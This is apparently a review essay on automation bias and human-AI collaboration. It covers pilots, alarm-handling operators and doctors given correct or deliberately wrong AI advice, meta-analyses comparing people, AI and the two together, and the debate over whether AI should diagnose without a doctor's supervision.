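An aid that is nearly always right creates a different problem, because people stop looking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) also measured errors of omission in the flight simulation where students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the same accurate instruments, so the difference must have come from having the aid.

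Professional pilots made both errors too. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with a highly automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report or carry out correctly. The simulator also displayed a false engine fire warning while the engine's other instruments read normal, and almost every pilot who saw it shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. These false memories suggest that the pilots had not weighed the conflicting evidence, although acting on a doubtful fire warning can be sensible.

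In later experiments by the same group, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. Students made fewer errors when the experimenters told them they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that the pattern of an aid's failures also affects how many of them people notice. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose and fell for others. Participants noticed about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it changed. When watching the engine was their only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults with either system.

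Varying reliability presumably helped because it kept giving people a reason to look. Building that into a real system would be strange, but a designer could get a similar effect by occasionally handing a task back to the operator. The result with a single task suggests that people missed faults because of how they divided their attention, since they could detect the faults when they looked.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. Someone who rarely checks a gauge because the alarm nearly always works may be dividing limited time sensibly, and warning them about complacency would not give them more time.

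The automation in these experiments also failed far more often than automation in service. Parasuraman's automatic system missed at least one fault in eight, while a pilot might go years without seeing a certified aircraft system fail. Professionals who see failures so rarely could miss more of them than the volunteers did. Their training and the danger to life would tend to make them miss fewer, and the experiments do not show which influence is stronger.

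### Airline pilots and resolution advisories

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested how airline pilots behave when a resolution advisory interrupts normal work. The pilots flew a simulator with a complete version of TCAS in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, while an air traffic controller directed their path. The experimenters urged them to use their best judgement to resolve any conflict.

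The pilots complied fully in 68% of the runs, and on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. In the runs without full compliance, they therefore departed from the advisory for an average of about 11% of its duration. That average could come from many brief lapses or from a few outright refusals among much shorter lapses. The refusals would be much more dangerous, especially if the other aircraft were following a coordinated advisory.

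Pritchett and Fleming then tried to raise compliance. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme improved compliance. Having the aircraft carry out the advisory automatically had mixed results. The display and training results are some evidence that the pilots lacked understanding of the advisories more than they lacked information about the traffic. They are also consistent with the finding that training fails to prevent automation bias, because the pilots had to learn to follow an adviser that is usually right, whereas people with automation bias need to keep checking one.

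The 68% is not a reliable estimate of how often crews disobey advisories in flight. An instruction to use one's best judgement invites departures that the rules forbid. Pilots in an experiment on collision avoidance also have reason to expect a conflict, so an advisory surprises them much less than it would in flight. These two differences could bias the result in opposite directions.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

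Operators in chemical plants and refineries often have difficulty because many alarms arrive at once. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments that researchers at Louisiana State University ran with a pipeline simulator. Students handled alarms equally quickly at rates of one, two, five and ten per ten minutes. They were slower at 20 per ten minutes, though less so if the screen grouped the alarms by priority.

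In the second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates of 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes, well above what industry guidelines recommend. They needed an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes means one every 20 seconds, so a queue began to form at that rate. If operators dealt with alarms one at a time, they would finish about 23 of every 30. They saved time for the important alarms by spending less on low-priority ones.

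The professionals repeated part of the students' test. They did no better than the students at ten alarms per ten minutes, but were about twice as fast at 20. A test in calm conditions could therefore miss most of the value of experience. The results set only an upper limit on what operators can manage, because the operators in the experiment had none of the phone calls, paperwork and routine adjustments of a normal shift.

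A high alarm rate usually comes with a high proportion of irrelevant alarms, but an experiment can vary the two separately. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, asked 45 people to classify messages in a scrolling list while judging whether pairs of rotated figures matched. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were relevant. People detected relevant messages less well when messages arrived every second than at the slower rates. The proportion of relevant messages made no measurable difference.

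Stanton and colleagues concluded that designers should focus less on suppressing irrelevant alarms and more on defining and presenting alarms well. In an earlier experiment they cite, operators needed more control actions and more time to bring a plant under control when a system removed 80% of alarms. Some of the removed alarms may have been useful for tracking the state of the plant, even though they required no action.

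Their own experiment gives weaker support for that conclusion. Each combination of rate and proportion had only five participants, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also had to classify every message, so the experiment could not test the main danger of irrelevant alarms, which is that people stop attending to them.

### An AI recommender in a simulated chemical plant

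Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four levels of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. The first group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. The second had the same procedures, with the alarms ranked by priority. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI recommender. Each group's support differed from the previous group's in one way, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each change.

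All the participants faced the same three faults. In one, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and in another, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the hardest, a failed temperature control threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Ranking the alarms helped most with this last fault, where fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Unlike suppression, ranking leaves every alarm available to the operator. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference.

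The recommender described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) uses a network of probabilities linking the plant's valves, flows and pressures. It uses this network to identify the fault, predict the next ten minutes and choose the actions with the best expected result. When the pressure control fails, for example, it recommends switching to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A separate program, which has learned by trial and error, selects a specific value of 5.6. The recommender uses this value only if it lies within the original range.

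The table shows the average time participants took to switch the affected system to manual control. The analysis covered 42 people, half of whom had the recommender and half of whom had on-screen procedures alone.

| Fault | Without the AI | With the AI | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
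| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

For the two easier faults, people with the AI also restored the pressure sooner and set off fewer alarms. But the share of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the groups for any of the three faults. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in failures. It is good evidence that the AI made people faster at simple problems, but it did not clearly show that the AI helped in the alarm flood, where help mattered most.

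This may be partly because many participants did not use the AI. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many preferred the written procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both, but stopped using the AI when its shorter instructions seemed to conflict with the full procedure. Participants were no more willing to follow a human adviser. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did.

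The effects on workload were mixed. Participants' overall workload ratings did not differ with the AI, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their summary that it reduced workload. Only frustration, one of the six parts of the questionnaire, was clearly lower with the AI. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, later found that the pupils of people using the AI were 5% to 9% smaller, a sign of lower mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

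The clearest disadvantage of the AI was lower situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. The experimenters interrupted participants with questions about the plant, and those with the AI scored lower. When participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the two groups did not differ, so people with the AI apparently did not notice that they understood less. The researchers suggest that people with the AI relied too much on its recommendations, while those who worked through the full procedures learned more about the fault. Another possible explanation is that people who fixed the fault sooner had less time to study it.

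Understanding the plant matters most when the advice is wrong, because the operator then has to notice the mistake and decide what to do instead. The experiment included no deliberately wrong recommendations, so it could not test whether the operators who were faster but less aware would have caught one.

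## Experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice

Several experiments have tested whether doctors notice when an AI system's advice is wrong. Some researchers planted the errors, while others used errors that a working AI system made.

### Planted errors in scans

In a widely cited 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for the patient. For each image, the researchers showed a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

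| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it includes any help that the right advice gave. Dratsch and colleagues compared images with right and wrong advice, but had no readings made without advice. But radiologists working alone would hardly misjudge four images in five, so the wrong advice must have caused many of the errors. The advantage of experience is less certain, because the most experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

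A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only seven times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times. Experience seems to have fully protected the very experienced readers, but only partly protected the radiologists in the mammogram study. Both studies had so few experts that this difference could be chance.

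An AI system can also mislead by failing to mark a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These trained professionals relied on the absence of a mark, though the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of images with many AI errors.

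What an experiment scores also affects how much AI influence it detects. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, recorded both the BI-RADS category and the plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the AI. An experiment that scored only the category would have counted these cases as resistance to the wrong advice.

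### Doctors trained to question AI

The radiologists in these studies had no choice about seeing the advice, but in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues let doctors decide whether to look at it. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

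Half of the doctors could see the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

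The loss among doctors who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger than 14 points, because only half of the cases in the second group contained errors. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, which probably diluted the effect further.

In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong AI advice. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI. Doctors who received three good recommendations and three bad ones did worse than those who received only good ones, but they might still have done as well as doctors with no AI advice.

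### Errors that the AI made itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The system searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight language model, to answer a question, and cites the passages it used. The researchers planted no errors in its answers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

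Doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and made a final choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The published counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened in every kind of case.

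| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 decisions: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 48 decisions: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 decisions: 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and the resistance rate was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%, so the doctors clearly did not defer to CORA on everything. But CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, and the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting all its answers. They lost 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice, so under-reliance lost them more than three times as many right answers as the false reliance named in the paper's title.

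Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could have come from doctors reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without CORA. The bottom row of the table counts against this, because doctors who were wrong at first corrected themselves in 110 of 171 cases when CORA was right and in none of 44 when it was wrong. If reconsidering alone had produced many corrections, a few should have appeared among the 44, even if those questions were harder and the wrong advice discouraged doctors from changing their answers.

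### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The doctors' use of CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

| | Doctor saw support in at least one citation | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resistance rate | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer nearly always kept it if the citations looked irrelevant, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

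The fall from 92% to 35% rests on only 48 decisions, about one per doctor, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%. The doctors themselves judged whether citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer, rather than being randomly assigned supportive or unsupportive ones. A doctor who already doubted her choice may therefore have been more likely to see the citation as supporting another, so the citation may not have caused her to change her mind. In an experiment with 257 medical students by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, which makes it more plausible that the displayed reasoning influenced the doctors.

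Even if the citations did persuade the doctors and so contributed to the low resistance rate, trusting them was reasonable. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation and 66% of the time otherwise. The table's counts show that when a doctor disagreed with CORA but saw support in a citation, and one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). A doctor who switched to CORA's answer in all 144 would have been right 121 times, while the doctors in the study were right 101 times.

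The same calculation is unfavorable to the doctors where they saw no support. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but the doctors adopted its answer in only 17 of the 50. Their resistance rate was high, at 92%, because they rejected most of CORA's answers, including 33 correct ones.

### Right answers overturned in pathology

The share of right answers that doctors give up depends on the denominator used. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7% in an experiment with 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs to work reliably.

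Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (the 7%) moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. The 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or the specialist was wrong to begin with, so the figure does not mean that specialists resisted 93% of bad advice. For doctors using CORA, the rate on the same measure was 2.3% (17 of 736), even though they gave in to 35% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer.

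Correct AI estimates corrected only 29 answers that had been on the wrong side of the 25% line, so by this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet on average it brought the specialists' estimates closer to the truth. This can happen because an estimate can move from 60% to a more accurate 45% without crossing the line, while a small error near 25% changes the result.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Specialists find these percentages hard to judge by eye, and one who estimates 28% one day might estimate 22% two weeks later without any advice. A second unaided reading would have measured this variation. A statistical model of all 560 estimates provides better evidence of the AI's influence. In that model, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's own earlier number had a weight of 0.55.

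Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The same number of answers were overturned with the countdown as without it, 19 in each case, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Specialists also gave the AI's number more weight under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, which would protect them from its mistakes but also deprive them of some of its good advice.

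### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

In all these experiments, the doctors had to judge each recommendation on its merits. In practice, they may also see how their patients fare, and could learn from this that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people in total who said they were practising doctors.

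Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the classification meant nothing. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

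| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients who got it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
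| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors believed the classification in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, their general attitudes to AI had no measurable effect on how often they gave the drug.

The first result is less damning than it looks, because the average doctor treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance could easily produce a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates, so the data gave only weak evidence against the AI. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether the AI had been tested, and a doctor who assumed it had would need stronger evidence to abandon it.

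The second result is harder to excuse because the average doctor gave the drug to about 35 patients and withheld it from about 25, and the two sets recovered equally often. A comparison that large should have made the doctors seriously doubt a rating of 68 out of 100. In both experiments, the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors may have judged the drug by recoveries after treatment and paid little attention to recoveries without it. If so, they reasoned wrongly about cause and effect, and the AI's labels led them to apply that mistake to one group of patients.

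In a real clinic, doctors would have more information about each patient, but they would learn about outcomes later and less often. A doctor who follows the AI and withholds a treatment never learns whether it would have worked.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that misinformation from a human colleague does the same harm. On this view, the experiments are evidence about how doctors take advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the effect.

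None of the experiments described so far can answer this, because none included a comparison group that received the same wrong advice from a human. An earlier experiment by Vinas and her colleagues hints at an answer, because members of the public stuck with the same false classification even though nobody had told them it came from an AI.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, and each doctor received wrong advice in two of the eight cases. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

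Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both specialties, and the supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it. On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of all the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

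This is good evidence for the objection, though finding no significant difference does not rule out a modest one. The evidence also dates from 2021, before doctors had everyday experience with language models, so the label "AI" may mean something different to them now.

The experiment changed only the label on the advice, but in practice AI advice differs from a colleague's in other ways. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software may present its diagnosis first and lead them to look for signs that confirm it. Doctors also consult colleagues about a few difficult patients, while an AI system can give advice on every patient. A flaw in one AI system can mislead doctors in every hospital that uses it, while a flaw in one colleague's judgment affects fewer patients.

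If the objection is right, wrong AI advice still harms patients just as much, but a hospital should compare the AI's error rate with that of the colleague a doctor would otherwise have asked. An AI that errs less often could reduce the total amount of bad advice, even if doctors are equally poor at resisting errors from either. Teaching doctors to distrust machines would also be a poor remedy, because the radiologists in this experiment already thought less of the AI's advice and that did not help them.

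### How often the advice is wrong

The researchers deliberately gave wrong advice on 30% of the main set of mammograms, half of the cases for one of Qazi's groups and a quarter of the chest X-rays. Sánchez notes that the rate in the mammogram study is far above that of systems in clinical use. Researchers need frequent errors because each doctor has time for only a few cases, but this makes overall accuracy in the experiment a poor guide to accuracy in practice. If the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right advice and their accuracy with wrong advice both stayed the same, they would be right about 62% of the time with advice that is wrong in 30% of cases, and about 77% of the time with advice that is wrong in 5%.

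But doctors would probably not keep the same accuracy. Like pilots with highly reliable automation, they may be worse at catching errors when errors are rare.

Planted errors also fall on different cases from real ones. An AI system tends to fail on difficult cases, where the doctor may fail as well. Doctors using CORA were right at first on 73% of the questions it answered correctly, but on only 52% of those it got wrong. In nearly half of CORA's errors, then, the doctor's first answer was already wrong. Planting an error in an easy case creates a risk of harm that a real system would seldom create.

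To calculate how often an AI system turns a doctor's right answer into a wrong one, multiply three numbers: how often the AI is wrong, how often the doctor alone would have been right in those cases, and how often she then follows the AI's advice instead. For CORA, that was 12.5% × 52% × 35%, or 2.3% of decisions. Experiments with planted errors estimate only the third number, under conditions that may make doctors unusually wary. A hospital could measure the first two by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and later checking both against the confirmed result. The third would take much longer to measure for a highly accurate system, because the hospital would have to wait for enough of its rare mistakes.

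## Comparisons of person, AI and the two together

Experiments with wrong advice measure one way in which a doctor and an AI system can make mistakes together. Doctors with an AI can also do better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone, so a hospital choosing whether the doctor or the AI should make the final decision needs studies that test doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

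### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

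The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they scored 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better in a given experiment.

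Within this average, the pair beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Both results appeared in one experiment cited in the meta-analysis, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. In sorting bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

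Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Part of the split would occur even if they weren't. A person who always ignores the AI falls short of the better partner only when the AI is better, and then by the full difference between them. Ignoring the AI would have left people level with the better partner on the birds and 18 percentage points behind on the hotel reviews. The nine-point gain on the birds does require some skill in choosing between the person's answer and the AI's.

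Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no measurable difference on average, but the type of task mattered. When people chose among fixed options, as they do with most advisories, person-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. When people wrote or designed something, pairs did better by 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis included only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone. That leaves out much of medicine, where a doctor may have to examine the patient before the AI has any information to use.

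### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI in those experiments predated current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. An agent from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It found no errors in the extracted figures, but disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include, in cases where it could not open the full text.

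The overall pattern was the same. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outliers. In the 2024 results, adding AI produced a wide gain over the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but this did not clearly recur with generative AI. The evidence that stronger people benefit from weaker AI is therefore less secure than the 2024 figures suggest.

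Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it, but the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways that might explain the result. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so a hospital cannot learn from most of this research whether its doctors do better with the AI than the AI does alone.

### Doctors with language models

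Results from medicine are similar but less clear-cut. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone or than whichever of the two was stronger. These results do not establish that adding a doctor made the decisions worse.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known single trial, which dates from late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each,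 and the proposed next steps.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The table shows this result alongside the dermatology experiment with CORA and the two tasks from the 2024 meta-analysis.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Share of the AI's lead that the person made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
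| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | The person was ahead |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 71% | 88% | 83% | 71% |
| Written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |

The doctors with GPT-4 stand out for gaining so little. They had an empty chat window and had to decide what to ask, whereas the doctors in the dermatology experiment saw CORA's complete answer to every question. More than half of the doctors with GPT-4 used language models less than once a month or had hardly used one before. GPT-4 reached 92% alone with instructions that the researchers had refined over several attempts, so the doctors may never have seen answers of that quality, let alone rejected them. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained more from a model set up to work with them.

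The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. It gave points for each relevant finding a doctor listed, and a language model can write out a complete list much faster than a person can. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

### MAI-DxO

The 2024 trial is best read as history because GPT-4 is now an old model. In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that uses a language model to play a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version with five roles. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests to distinguish them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one keeps costs down, and one checks for errors.

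The test resembles a consultation more than a written case does. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and gives out only what they ask for. If they order a test the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the final diagnosis out of five, and a four still counts as correct because the patient's care would be much the same.

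EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. This result is more relevant to ordinary practice than the result on the journal's cases, which are unusually instructive and difficult. It is also some evidence against the complaint that the AI outperforms doctors only on medical puzzles.

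The scores come from doctors and MAI-DxO working separately, so they do not show what the two would achieve together. They do show how little room there is for mistaken overrides. If the errors were independent, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of the very hard cases, and only the AI in about 53%. A doctor who kept all of her right answers in that 6% would still do worse than the AI if she rejected its right answer in more than about 12% of the 53%. On the emergency cases, the limit would be about 22%. (This is the same reckoning as the team-accuracy formula.)

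Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were generalists and could not consult specialists, as they would in a difficult case. The comparison is therefore fair to a generalist working alone but not to a hospital. The test also had no effect on any patient's health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

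### The case for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI could soon give better care alone than under a doctor's supervision. According to Medical Economics, their essay argues that language models already do better than doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. The 2024 meta-analysis found that when AI alone does better than a person alone, adding the person lowers the AI's performance. A doctor who checks the AI's work and corrects its supposed errors is therefore likely to make care worse.

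The essay gives two reasons why this would happen. People tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work alone on some clinical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

Individual experiments support the claim that doctors' overrides can make results worse. The radiologists reading knee scans and the doctors using CORA both rejected too much good advice, and would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice. But this alone doesn't justify the recommendation to remove the doctor. If the harm comes from mistaken overrides, a hospital could restrict overrides and keep the doctor for other work, such as examining the patient and noticing what the record leaves out.

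The essay also compares medicine to chess. For some years, a person and a computer playing together could beat a computer, but by 2017 computers alone were better than the best mixed teams. A chess program has complete information about the board, though, while a diagnostic system has only what someone has given it or entered in the record. The system can therefore lack a crucial fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, which has no equivalent in chess.

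### Replies to the argument

Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Testing AI working alone on patients would settle the matter, but law, regulation and payment rules make such tests hard to run. In one trial they cite that did involve patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That is a strong result for a narrow task with a measurable target, but the trial did not compare the AI alone with the AI under a doctor's supervision.

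Another study came closer to practice by using real emergency patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model, tested by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, matched and often outperformed doctors. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects that the task was to give a second opinion on a case rather than to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. The model also depended on records that hospital staff had already compiled.

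Some studies still find doctors as good as AI or better, including on patients with unusual features. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers an April 2026 study in which models were accurate about the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors need that list early in a case, before tests have pointed to an answer. If newer models have the same weakness, doctors could have reason to defer to AI more at the end of a case than at the start.

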